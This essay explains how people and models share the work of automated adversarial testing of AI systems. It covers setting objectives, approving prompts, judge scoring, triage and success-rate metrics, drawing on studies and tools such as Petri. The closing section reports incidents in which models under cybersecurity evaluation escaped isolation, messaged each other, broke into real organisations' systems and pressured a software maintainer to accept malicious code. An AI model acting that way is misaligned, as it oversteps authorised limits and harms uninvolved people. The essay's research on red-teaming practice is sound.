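# Where human judgment belongs in largely automated adversarial testing of AI systems

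## How automated adversarial testing works and where a person can decide

Adversarial testing, or red teaming, is the deliberate search for inputs or situations that make an AI system fail. A developer may want to know whether a chatbot will help with a crime, leak a customer's address or recommend a dangerous product. Ordinary use may reveal such failures only after they have hurt somebody, so people or other models attack the system first. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) says the company uses manual, automated and mixed methods. The system under test is the target. A person who writes or chooses attacks is a tester, and a person who checks the outputs, scores or findings of an automated pipeline is a reviewer.

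Models now write most of the attacks, run them and score the results. Even academic tests can be large. For *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) sent 22,500 attacks to five models and had another model classify the answers because there were too many to review by hand. People can review only part of such a test, so somebody has to choose which part. They can set the objective, approve the prompts, score the outputs or sort the findings, and each task gives them a different kind of control.

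### From paid testers to attacker models

The early large exercises relied on people throughout. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States to converse with an Anthropic AI assistant and make it behave badly. At each turn the tester saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, and at the end rated the success of the attack from 0 to 4. The researchers let testers decide for themselves what counted as harmful. The same person chose the line of attack, wrote it, compared the replies and scored the result. Roughly 50 people produced about 80 percent of the 38,961 attacks.

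Earlier the same year, in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had used a language model as the attacker. They gave it the opening of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and sampled continuations until they had half a million different questions. A large chatbot answered each one, and a classifier (a smaller model that they had trained to recognise offensive text) marked 18,444 of the replies, or 3.7 percent, as offensive. Human judgment entered at an earlier stage, because the classifier had learned from conversations in which paid workers provoked a chatbot and marked its replies.

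The most obvious reason for automating was volume. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, point out that a generative system has effectively unlimited possible inputs but a fixed pool of testers, and that most organisations adopting these systems lack the expertise, people and time for rigorous testing. Cost was another reason. Ganguli and colleagues paid most of their testers between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 each. Half a million conversations at that price would cost $750,000 to $950,000, though a single question like those Perez and colleagues generated takes less work than a conversation.

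The evidence for the third reason, exposure to harmful material, is more mixed. Testers have to read disturbing text and sometimes invent it. Yet the 2022 crowdworkers, who received warnings and could pick topics they could tolerate, mostly enjoyed the task and reported no significant negative emotions. Automation does not end the exposure either. Feffer and colleagues found narratives of murder, abuse and self-harm when they read a selection of their machine-generated results. A pipeline reduces how much people read, but the text it sends them is likely to be the most disturbing.

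On some tasks, attacker models, which write or refine the test inputs, have since outperformed people. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained against defending models that were learning at the same time. In scenarios from a 2025 contest in prompt injection (planting instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page), the attacker found more working attacks than the human red-teamers had. This is evidence about finding attacks once a goal is set, but it leaves open who should set the goal and who should judge whether an attack has reached it.

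### One loop, step by step

An online shop might want its assistant to recommend products without making medical claims. Park and colleagues tested a conversational shopping assistant, and one of their cases concerns food supplements as a substitute for medicine.

The loop starts with an **objective**, which here is to find messages that lead the assistant to say that a product treats, prevents or manages a disease. The objective needs a rule for borderline cases, such as whether the assistant may call a herbal tea "calming" or repeat a health claim from the packaging. Whoever sets the objective decides these cases for every later step, and also decides what nobody will look for. A search for medical claims will find an invented battery life only by accident. Feffer and colleagues, who reviewed the instructions behind 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, conclude that an exercise cannot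 certify the absence of harms it never prescribed. Models can take over part of the work of setting objectives. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a loop with four roles, the first of which is a goal generator. OpenAI has used a model to brainstorm examples of illicit advice for an attacker to pursue, though somebody still has to decide that illicit advice is the subject.

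Next the attacker model proposes an input. In the shop's case, it might pose as a customer whose mother cannot afford her medication and ask which supplement would manage her blood sugar instead. In **prompt approval**, a person can approve, edit or reject the input before it reaches the target. This also gives the tester some control over variety. After seeing ten supplement questions, for example, they can ask for one about knee braces. The tester does not yet know how the target will answer, so they can only judge whether a question is worth asking. With half a million questions, they can review only samples or the templates used to generate them.

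Suppose the target then recommends a herbal capsule that "helps manage blood sugar". In a multi-turn test, the attacker model reads this reply and presses further, perhaps by asking whether the mother can stop taking her tablets.

The next step is **scoring**, in which a model called the judge assesses whether the target's output is a failure. The judge receives the objective and the output and returns either a yes or no, or a grade that someone has to convert to a yes or no by choosing a cutoff. Feffer and colleagues used a ten-point scale and counted six or more as a successful attack. A person who scores in the judge's place, or overrules it, decides what is recorded as a fact about the target.

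An automated loop also uses the scores to choose which attempts to keep and refine. It may show the best ones to the attacker model as examples to imitate, or reward the attacker in training for producing more like them. Perez and colleagues tried both. In the most aggressive version of their reward training, over 40 percent of the questions drew an offensive reply, but 78 percent of the questions contained the word "invisible". Training had raised the success rate but narrowed the search, mostly to questions about what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. A faulty judge can also misdirect the search. If the shop's judge wrongly flagged every mention of "wellness", the attacker would drift towards thousands of harmless wellness questions. A reviewer who corrects scores while the loop is running therefore changes where it searches next, whereas corrections made after the run change only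 the count of successful attacks.

After the pipeline reports its findings, someone has to do **triage**, which means deciding which machine-flagged findings to confirm, rank, merge, fix or drop. Forty flagged conversations about supplements may come from one weakness, such as the assistant repeating whatever the seller wrote in the product listing. The person doing triage can read whole conversations and has a direct say in what the shop fixes, but won't see a medical claim that the judge scored as harmless, because it never reaches the list.

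Petri, an open-source testing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, divides these decisions between people and models. Researchers write seed instructions in plain language describing what they want to investigate. An attacker model, called the auditor, builds a simulated scenario around each seed and converses with the target, and a judge model scores the transcript on several dimensions. According to Anthropic, people then review the most concerning transcripts. People therefore take part at the start and the end, but not in the conversations or the judge's scoring. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) shows how much automated activity can follow from the seeds: the second version of Petri came with 181 of them, and in the paper's experiments each could lead to a conversation of up to 30 auditor turns. This division of work matters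 because Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Feffer and colleagues noticed that people tend to move between attacking and judging, while automated pipelines mostly give each model one role. A human tester who is trying to elicit medical claims and receives an insult instead can recognise it as a different failure and follow it up. A judge model with a narrow criterion may score the same reply as harmless, in which case the attacker model gets no signal that the target failed.

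Human exercises can also split the roles, sometimes for good reason. In *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), 227 testers produced 8,360 dialogues, and a pool of 308 annotators and arbitrators assessed them. Participants could do more than one kind of task, but nobody saw the same dialogue twice. Two annotators rated each dialogue on a four-point scale and explained their ratings. If the ratings were two or more steps apart, a third person read both explanations and added another rating. The split therefore brought in second and third opinions. In an automated loop, the split also matters because the score goes straight back into the search, often before any person has seen it.

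### Three degrees of machine involvement

Machines can be involved in each of the four decisions to a different degree, and Park and colleagues name these degrees. A task is *automated* when a model performs it and nobody reviews each output. It is *augmented* when a model proposes, drafts or flags something and a person reviews it and decides. It is *reserved* when people do it without the model's help.

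The labels apply to individual tasks, and one pipeline can contain all three. Park and colleagues designed a workflow for testing the shopping assistant, and 71 auditors later tried it. A model suggests attacks, and the tester picks, edits or discards them (augmented). The tester alone reads the assistant's replies and decides whether to continue the attack (reserved). A second model flags possible failures for the tester to confirm, and a third drafts the report. Grouping finished reports into patterns is automated, while deciding which patterns matter is reserved for the shop's own specialists. The researchers based this division on earlier studies and 15 consultation sessions with industry practitioners, and they present it as one possible arrangement.

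Under the same scheme, Petri's attacks and scores are automated, and its triage is augmented because the judge's scores help determine which transcripts people open. But "augmented" is a broad category that includes both a tester who rewrites every suggestion and one who clicks "accept" 200 times in an hour.

### Counting failures

Comparing the four places requires a few measures, illustrated here with counts from one study. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, collected 1,040 replies from two language models under an automated attack. One researcher labelled every reply by hand. The team also ran several automated evaluators on the same replies, including Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta. The counts below are derived from the misses and extra flags the team reports for Llama Guard 3.

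| | Person: failure | Person: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: failure | 45 | 20 | 65 |
| Judge: harmless | 3 | 972 | 975 |
| Total | 48 | 992 | 1,040 |

The 20 harmless replies that the judge scored as failures are false positives, and the 3 failures that it scored as harmless are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real failures, here 45 of 65, or 69 percent. Recall is the share of real failures that get flagged, here 45 of 48, or 94 percent. The base rate is the share of all attempts that are real failures, here 48 of 1,040, or 4.6 percent. These figures are calculated as if one person's labels were the truth, but Wan and colleagues call those labels only a reference point.

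The raw agreement rate would be a poor measure of how well the judge detects harmful replies. The judge agrees with the person on 98 percent of the replies, but a judge that labeled every reply harmless would agree on 95 percent without detecting any harmful ones.

The base rate also governs how much of a reviewer's time goes on false alarms. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out the relation. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the share of harmless outputs that the judge wrongly flags, then the expected share of outputs flagged is

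*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*).

With the counts above, *f* is 20 of 992, about 2 percent, and the formula returns the 6.3 percent that the judge flagged. If the developer then repairs most of the weaknesses and the base rate falls to 0.5 percent, a judge that is no better or worse than before will flag about 2.5 percent of the outputs. Fewer than one in five of those will be real failures, so review becomes more tedious as the target gets safer.

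Most red-teaming studies report the attack success rate as their headline figure, but the term has more than one meaning. Wan and colleagues use it for the share of attempts that an evaluator counts as successful, which is 6.3 percent according to the judge above and 4.6 percent according to the person. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that many published rates instead give the share of *goals* that an attacker reached, often after many tries at each. The two rates can differ widely. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *K* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. An attack that works 1 percent of the time therefore has a 98 percent chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

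The number 392 comes from a published comparison in which one method sampled that many answers to each harmful request and the other sampled only one. The reported success rates were 89 and 31 percent. To measure the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues gave a small Llama 2 model 160 supposedly harmful requests 50 times each, using no attack technique and a setting that makes answers more random. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one of the 50 answers counted as a success.

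## Setting the objective: who decides what counts as a failure

An attack success rate depends on what the developer counts as a failure. Setting the objective for the shopping assistant means choosing a harm (medical claims), making a rule for borderline words such as "calming" and, less obviously, ranking failures by severity. Telling a customer to stop taking her tablets could kill her, while repeating a slogan from the packaging will probably only waste her money.

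If the shop leaves a harm off the list, it may mistake the lack of findings for evidence of safety. Without a ranking by severity, one piece of deadly advice can go unnoticed in totals dominated by a thousand repeated slogans. A bad rule can do the most damage because an attacker model trained on it gets steadily better at producing the wrong thing, while a human tester who misunderstands a rule wastes only an afternoon.

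### Writing the rule from the target's own outputs

In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) tried to make OpenAI's GPT-3 state falsehoods. They ran the same attack with a ready-made rule for identifying falsehoods and with one they had built from GPT-3's outputs. Most automated attacks at the time started from an existing classifier. The researchers objected that a team that can already recognise bad outputs could simply filter them out, so they began with only a vague idea of the failure. Their objection goes a little far, since filters miss things and developers still want to know which inputs cause trouble.

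In the first step, *explore*, they asked GPT-3 for weird facts, random facts, amazing facts and so on. They discarded the 15 percent of sentences that least resembled factual claims, grouped the rest by similarity and sampled evenly from the groups, so common kinds of sentence would not crowd out rare ones.

In the second step, *establish*, people labelled 20,000 of these statements, with two labellers per statement. The obvious labels were true and false by common knowledge, but the team read the samples and found that many statements were neither, such as "Rainforests are amazing places", so they added a third label. Sixty percent of the statements counted as true, 22 percent as false and 18 percent as neither. The researchers then trained five classifiers on the labels.

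In the third step, *exploit*, they trained a small language model to write prompts. They rewarded it when the classifiers were confident that GPT-3's reply was false, and also when the prompts in a batch differed from one another. Without the reward for variety, the small model wrote the same prompt in 61 of 100 samples.

The team repeated the attack with classifiers trained on CREAK, an existing collection of true and false claims that had no "neither" label. These classifiers marked 95 percent of the replies as false, compared with 74 percent for the classifiers built from GPT-3's outputs. But the replies in the CREAK run tended to be toxic text about violent events, which made no claim that could be true or false. The attacker had found a kind of text that the classifiers mislabelled, which raised the attack's reported success rate.

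The custom rule had faults too. In validation, its classifiers recognised only 44 percent of the falsehoods and 19 percent of the "neither" statements. The attacker settled on garbled sentences about Republicans, Democrats and Russia, which Casper and colleagues connect with political misinformation. This looks closer to the goal than the CREAK run did, but the 74 percent still comes from the classifiers. The labellers also marked a sentence about camels storing water in their humps as true, because the rule concerned common knowledge and many people believe it. The rule therefore doesn't reward an attacker for popular misconceptions, though a chatbot could easily repeat them to customers.

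The researchers also tried using ChatGPT in place of the human labellers. It marked as false only about a quarter of the statements that people had marked as false, and the attacker also exploited flaws in the classifiers trained on its labels. That was a 2023 model, and current ones would probably label far better. But the researchers gave ChatGPT the three labels to use, after people reading the outputs had decided that two were too few.

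### Why a rule fixed in advance is incomplete

People often discover what they object to only when they see it. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), researchers watched nine practitioners use a tool called EvalGen to create automatic checks for a language model's outputs. The model had to pick out up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets. EvalGen suggested criteria and wrote candidate checks, as code or as instructions for a judge model. The participants graded outputs with a thumbs up or down, and EvalGen kept the checks that best matched their grades.

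The participants' criteria changed as they graded, which the researchers call *criteria drift*. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing ones. For example, two of them had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to relax this to most names. Other disagreements became apparent only from the outputs. Everyone wanted to exclude hashtags, but one participant meant that "#Nike" should produce no name, while another wanted "Nike" without the hash sign. Both received the same check, which suited only one of them.

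People therefore need criteria to grade outputs, but have to grade some outputs to find those criteria. One participant recommended requiring everyone to look at 20 or more examples first. The researchers argue that more time might not settle the criteria, because they depend partly on the outputs, and a new model or prompt will produce different outputs. They compare this to teachers revising a marking scheme as they grade assignments. The study is weak evidence about safety testing because it covered only nine developers, who each had up to 40 minutes and a harmless task. Still, "harmful medical advice" is vaguer than "no hashtags", so there is little reason to expect people to settle on what it means any sooner.

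Drift can make a rule worse as well as better. New criteria widen the search, but moving from "all" to "most" lowers the standard to fit what the model already does. A shop employee who has read a hundred mild health claims may start to let them pass. People need to be able to change the rule during a test, but they should record each change and the reason for it, and rescore earlier outputs under the new rule, so that others can tell whether the target improved or the rule became more lenient.

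To measure what people add by choosing the criteria, the same researchers compared EvalGen with SPADE, a system that generates its own criteria. On 100 product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks, built on human-chosen criteria, caught 73 percent of the bad outputs, while SPADE's nine caught 49 percent. Both sets wrongly failed 39 percent of the good outputs. On 84 outputs from doctor-patient calls, both caught a third of the bad ones. The researchers chose the criteria and graded the outputs themselves, and the two systems also select their checks differently, so the human choice of criteria may explain only part of the gain.

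### Steering an audit with a paragraph of text

Petri's seed instructions set much of the objective for an audit. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documents the tool's third version, which includes a one-paragraph seed about sycophancy towards a user in a manic episode. The auditor invents the user and drafts the target's system prompt (its standing instructions) from that paragraph. If the target pushes back, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else. The judge scores 38 built-in dimensions from 1 to 10 and cites the messages that support each score.

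The seed determines which harm an audit tests for, and the written description of each dimension sets the rule for scoring it. Researchers can replace both. Because the judge can score one transcript on many dimensions, an audit for sycophancy can also reveal deception. The scores don't fully settle severity, since flattery and sabotage can receive the same high score and someone still has to decide which matters more.

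A user who leaves the seed setting blank runs the whole built-in collection. This makes it easier to compare models, but whoever wrote the seeds then chooses which harms are tested. The shop would probably have to write its own seeds about herbal capsules. When Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit, it wanted outsiders to see the results as neutral. The default seeds are one place where neutrality matters, because they influence which failures developers look for in their own models.

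Bloom, another tool that Anthropic developed, requires less writing from its users. In the current version, documented in Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, the user describes a behaviour such as self-preservation and can add example transcripts as guidance. Models then generate the seed instructions and the judging dimensions. Different descriptions and settings produce different tests, so Meridian Labs asks users to cite results with the full configuration.

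If the shop describes the behaviour only as "makes medical claims", a model rather than the shop will decide whether "calming" counts. A few examples of what does and doesn't count would guide the model better than a longer general description. The shop could also check the generated judging dimensions before trusting any score.

### What instructions do to coverage

Instructions can also direct human testers. In STAR, Weidinger and colleagues generated sets of instructions with up to five parts. Each set included a rule to break, a level of aggressiveness and a kind of use to imitate, such as searching for information. Testers chose a topic before they began. For rules about hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also included a group to target, drawn at random from labels for race, gender or both.

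To measure the effect, the researchers took up to 4,000 dialogues each from STAR, Anthropic's 2022 crowdworker exercise and a red-teaming event at the hacker conference DEF CON. They added real conversations that users had flagged as undesirable and sorted everything into 20 clusters by theme. They conclude from a map of the dialogues that STAR's coverage was comparably broad, with little clustering.

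Their counts support the narrower conclusion that STAR was better aimed. Its three largest themes account for 56 percent of its dialogues, compared with 52 percent for Anthropic and 43 percent for DEF CON, so on this measure it was no less concentrated. But those themes were gender bias, racism and medical topics, as the instructions intended. The attacks were also spread fairly evenly across the demographic groups, except where the team could not recruit enough testers, as with non-binary people.

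Thirty percent of the flagged conversations fell into a cluster about advice and recommendations, compared with about 1 percent of the STAR dialogues and even less of the other two exercises. This does not prove that the exercises missed serious harm, because people flag annoying replies as well as dangerous ones. But it suggests an easy check that a developer can do before finalizing the list of harms, which is to compare it with what users already complain about.

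Comparisons between whole exercises cannot isolate the effect of instructions, because the testers, targets and rules differ too. Feffer and colleagues kept the attacker, the attack method and the judge constant and varied the instructions. They started from five texts that organisations such as Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute had used with human testers. A model rewrote each text for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broad version named only physical harm, the narrower one named loss of life, and the most specific added instructions for making a particular poison. Each of the 45 resulting sets of instructions produced 100 attacks against every target. The table gives the share of attempts that the judge counted as successful.

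| Harm named in the instructions | Broad | Narrower | Most specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |

No level of detail worked best in every case. For physical harm, specific instructions seem to have triggered the targets' defences. Against GLM-5.2, the largest target, the broad version succeeded in 13.9 percent of attempts and the most specific in 5.3 percent. A developer who tested only the named poison would get a reassuring figure, even though broader attacks drew harmful answers from the same model more than twice as often. The success rate combines answers of different severity, as the researchers acknowledge, so it doesn't show whether the answers to the broader attacks were as dangerous.

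Other features of the text also mattered. Instructions with worked examples succeeded in 21.7 percent of attempts, and those without in 14.4 percent. Instructions that explicitly defined harm succeeded less often than those that didn't, 15.1 percent against 18.7. Short and long instructions both did better than medium ones. These comparisons are weaker than those in the table because the examples and definitions were part of the five original texts, which also differed in other ways. The main patterns did appear again when the researchers used a frontier model as the attacker and as a target.

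In their statistical model, a typical change in the kind of harm shifts the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, and a typical change of target by 1.31. Since the choice of harm matters nearly as much as the choice of target, a success rate means little unless the reader knows the instructions that produced it. But the whole model explains only about 10 percent of the variation between attacks, so better wording does not guarantee the result of any single attempt.

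Choosing the attacker's instructions by success rate alone would be a mistake, because the rate can rise when attacks drift to easier failures. The definitions of harm specify which failures the developer cares about, but a team that looked only at the rate might delete them because they seem to lower it.

### Who supplies the first examples

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. One of them, a university researcher, argued that automated tools need experts from each field to create the first datasets and principles. He called this stage the "cold-start", when a field has no data, experience or template to build on. That is one person's opinion, but the tools support it to some extent. Petri needs a seed, Bloom needs a description, and Casper and colleagues' classifiers needed labelled statements.

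Subject expertise is not always enough. An engineer on a therapy chatbot said psychologists had helped guide its training. Their assessment questionnaires were sound, but users often became confused or dissatisfied when an AI administered them. Before the shop writes the rule for the supplement test, it needs both a pharmacist, who would know which claims are dangerous, and customers, who could show how they understand "helps manage blood sugar".

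In practice, managers and governments often decide what counts as a failure. One interviewee at a social media company worked from assigned keywords, and his team's discussions stayed within them. Another, an outside expert on a government chatbot, received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would reproduce them. Testing against a keyword list is easy to automate and check, but it misses any harm phrased in other words. Staff at an education company defined failure more broadly. They wanted to test for misleading content for schoolchildren, even though they usually called it "not good" rather than "harmful".

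Whoever sets the objective can also narrow it after an unwelcome result. A contractor told Ren and colleagues that his team had broken into the systems behind an AI weather service and generated fake disaster warnings, until the client's leaders ordered them to stop. Writing down an agreed list of harms before the test would at least make such a change visible. Requiring someone who is not responsible for the launch date to approve the change would also help.

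### Does the search need human ideas at all?

A result from August 2026 seems to count against giving people a large role at the start. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten failures in small language models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The agents proposed a method, trained the model, saw its scores and tried again.

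The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety. They started a new run from each idea and let the agents abandon the idea after a fair try. These 30 runs did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving five parallel agents five different human ideas did not help either.

The agents' best methods also beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people had offered ideas. That comparison favours the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents were also cheaper. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the human researchers received $150.

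But the human ideas were about *how to fix* a failure that people had already defined. Every run began with a briefing that described the behaviour and named three to five benchmarks, which are fixed tests with set scoring. Human judgment goes into a benchmark when somebody builds or chooses it, so an earlier version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), draws too sharp a contrast between "an objective benchmark" and "a fallible human". The study defines deception, for instance, as a model under pressure stating something it privately knows to be false. A model that misleads people with carefully chosen true statements falls outside that definition, however well the agents optimise against the benchmarks.

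The study shows how much depends on the choice of objective. When the agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. Chen and colleagues write that for new or rare failures with no benchmark, the agents "have nothing to hill-climb against". They propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. The experiment also did not remove human ideas altogether, because the agents in both sets of runs had read the same research literature.

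The result is a reason for red teams to let the attacker model choose the attack technique once people have specified the harm and the rule. It is not evidence about whether the shop should be looking for medical claims at all. To test that, researchers could ask people and models separately to predict the failures of an unreleased system, and compare both lists with what goes wrong after release.

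Chen and colleagues suggest two tools that would automate more of this work. One is a model that learns from earlier generations of AI systems to forecast which new failures the next generation will show. The other would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a full evaluation, though somebody would still have to notice the first examples and recognise them as failures.

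## Choosing prompts and approving tests before they run

Once the shop has decided that medical claims count as failures, the attacker model starts writing messages, which a person can review before they reach the target. Choosing a prompt means deciding whether it tests something worth testing, while authorising a test means deciding whether it may run against the target. A question about herbal capsules needs little authorisation if the assistant can only talk, but if it can also place orders, write to sellers or run code, the same question could lead it to do something that costs a stranger money.

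Reading every prompt takes too long to serve either purpose. At 20 seconds each, 100,000 prompts take about 556 hours, or nearly 14 weeks of full-time work. The half-million questions that Perez and colleagues generated in 2022 would take five times as long. Twenty seconds is enough to read a single question but not a long conversation. In a multi-turn test, most of the messages do not exist before the test starts, so the pipeline would have to stop for approval at every turn.

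Sampling helps reviewers choose prompts. A reviewer can read 400 randomly drawn prompts in a little over two hours and estimate, to within about five percentage points, what share of the batch is irrelevant or repetitive. But if ten prompts in a batch of 100,000 would lead an agent to do something dangerous, the sample has only about a 4 percent chance of including any of them. Approval to run the tests therefore has to rest on something that covers every prompt, such as a limit on what the target can reach.

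### Models that suggest, people who pick

A person can also write prompts with a model's help instead of approving finished ones. Ribeiro and Lundberg introduced an early tool for this, AdaTest, in 2022. A language model generates tests meant to expose bugs in the target, and a person's feedback guides the next ones. According to the survey *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (2024), AdaTest made its users five to ten times more effective at finding bugs.

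When a model writes variations on a theme, someone still has to supply the theme. In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023), Rastogi and colleagues interviewed research experts as they used AdaTest, and turned their strategies into prompt templates that other people could reuse. In the shop's case, a template might ask for questions about a given product from a customer in a given predicament. The tester fills in the gaps with a hunch about where the assistant is weak, and the model writes the variations. The researchers then watched industry practitioners think aloud while using the extended tool, AdaTest++. They concluded that it helped people make sense of what they found and combined the strengths of people and models. Think-aloud sessions are useful for learning how people use a tool, but they don't measure well how many more failures people find with it.

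### What 71 testers did with AI help

Park and colleagues measured this on their shopping assistant. In February 2026, 71 students from one university course tested it twice, for 12 minutes with AI help and 12 minutes without. About half had the help first. Most of the students had no experience of red teaming.

With the help switched on, the students had all three aids from the workflow: suggested prompts, flagged failures and drafted reports. The suggestions came three at a time, each with its strategy and a reason for trying it. The judge, called the Detector, gave each flagged failure a type and a risk level. With the help switched off, the students did all of this themselves in the same interface. The attack success rate in the table is the share of a tester's prompts that counted as successful.

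| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent | 248 | 310 |
| Successful prompts | 11 | 51 |
| Mean attack success rate per tester | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Attack strategies per tester | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Product categories per tester | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Failure types per tester | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Prompts rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

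The success rate more than tripled, and the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. But while 30 students did better with help, six did worse and 35 found nothing with or without it. The individual rates are also based on few attempts. The average student sent three or four prompts per session, and one success in three tries counts as 33 percent.

Strategies per tester rose by about a third, but this overstates the gain in variety. The number of prompts also rose by a quarter, and a person who sends more prompts has more chances to try something new. The number of failure types rose only slightly, and the increase was not statistically significant. Students therefore found more ways to attack without looking for many more kinds of harm.

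As a group, the students had already used every strategy without help. The suggestions spread those strategies to more students, raising the median number using each strategy from 10 to between 21 and 22. Without help, only two students asked the assistant for private information, too few to show whether it protects such information. Such suggestions probably matter more to a team of three testers than to one of seventy.

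Suggestions can also narrow a tester's thinking. Of the 71 students, 33 sent only generated prompts, 21 sent only their own and 17 mixed the two. Twenty-four said the suggestions led them to attacks they might not have imagined, while ten thought their own prompts were more creative or effective. Six described anchoring, in which the examples pulled their later ideas towards the same form. One of the six noticed that they had begun to copy the style of the generated prompts. As a simple precaution, testers could write a prompt or two before seeing any suggestions, though Park and colleagues did not try this.

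### How an attempt came to count as a success

Generated prompts succeeded 19.1 percent of the time, compared with 12.9 percent for the students' own prompts in the same sessions. That difference could be chance. The more interesting comparison is between the students' own prompts in the two conditions, whose success rate rose from 4.4 to 12.9 percent. The students may have learned from the suggestions, or they may have attacked no better but recorded more replies as failures because a judge was now pointing out failures.

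The way the researchers labelled success makes it hard to tell these apart. Nobody checked the assistant's replies independently. GPT-5.2 read each student's reflections and final report and extracted the student's own conclusion about whether the attack had worked. Its instructions were not to judge the reply itself and to count an ambiguous reflection as a success. But the students submitted 150 of 160 machine-drafted reports unchanged, and the drafting model had been given the Detector's verdict, so that verdict could be recorded as the student's own conclusion.

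The Detector flagged a failure on 275 of the 310 turns in the assisted sessions. Students chose the same category as the Detector on 264 of those turns, and also the same severity on 222. This agreement may reflect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. One student admitted to spending little time thinking about the reports when working with the AI. Others said the Detector had caught safety problems they would have missed, and some complained that it flagged harmless replies.

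These figures do not fit together well. Only 51 turns counted as successes, so at least 224 of the flagged turns did not. If the students' conclusions were right, the Detector's precision was at most 19 percent. But if the students had adopted its verdicts along with its drafts, there should have been far more than 51 successes. Park and colleagues do not reconcile the numbers. Perhaps students filed a reply under "safety" because their prompt concerned safety, but still concluded that the assistant had handled it properly. In that case, the 96 percent match in categories reflects agreement about the topic and is weak evidence that the students agreed with the Detector that the assistant had failed.

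The researchers acknowledge that their success rate does not separate better attacks from changed judgments, and suggest that experts rescore the conversations without knowing which condition they came from. Until somebody does, the study supports only the claim that novices with these aids *reported* more failures. It cannot show how much each aid contributed, because all three were on or off together. Experienced testers might gain less, or might ignore bad suggestions more readily. The aids were also weak by current standards. They all ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning turned off, and so did the assistant under test, so attacker, judge and target may have shared blind spots. Most of the attacks were a single message.

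In a second study, four practitioners who worked at or with one e-commerce platform examined the students' results. One looked first at severity, one at the most common failure, and another at privacy, fairness and policy problems, however rare. They agreed that the attacking and judging models needed testing too, and one said, "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents". One wanted to know when the attack strategies were last updated, and another warned that generated prompts can "converge upon averages". They also wanted to replay a successful attack after a fix, which requires a record of the whole conversation and the version of every model involved.

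For a large run, the sensible way to approve prompts is probably to have a person approve the strategies, the example prompts and the list of products, read a sample of the generated prompts, and change the generator when the sample is dull. This takes hours instead of months, but it doesn't settle what the target may do with a prompt it receives.

### When a test reaches somebody else's system

A chatbot's worst reply stays in a log until somebody reads it, whereas an agent with tools can act for hours on one instruction. In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that models undergoing cybersecurity tests had acted against real people or companies. Those tests were designed to measure capability, not to search for misbehaviour, but an adversarial test of an agent needs the same permissions.

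Most of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice network. Testers usually switch off some of the safeguards that protect released models to find out the most the model can do.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to organisations' live systems. In the most serious, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January, which its first search of the logs had missed. The four cases involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

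OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes models that were supposed to work offline and separately. Agents looking for answers to their test found a way to leave each other messages, got onto the internet, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

The third case comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, whose *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one challenge with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst sequence, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer into accepting it. The last safeguard was the maintainer, a member of the public who had never agreed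 to take part in the test, and who refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

### Scope

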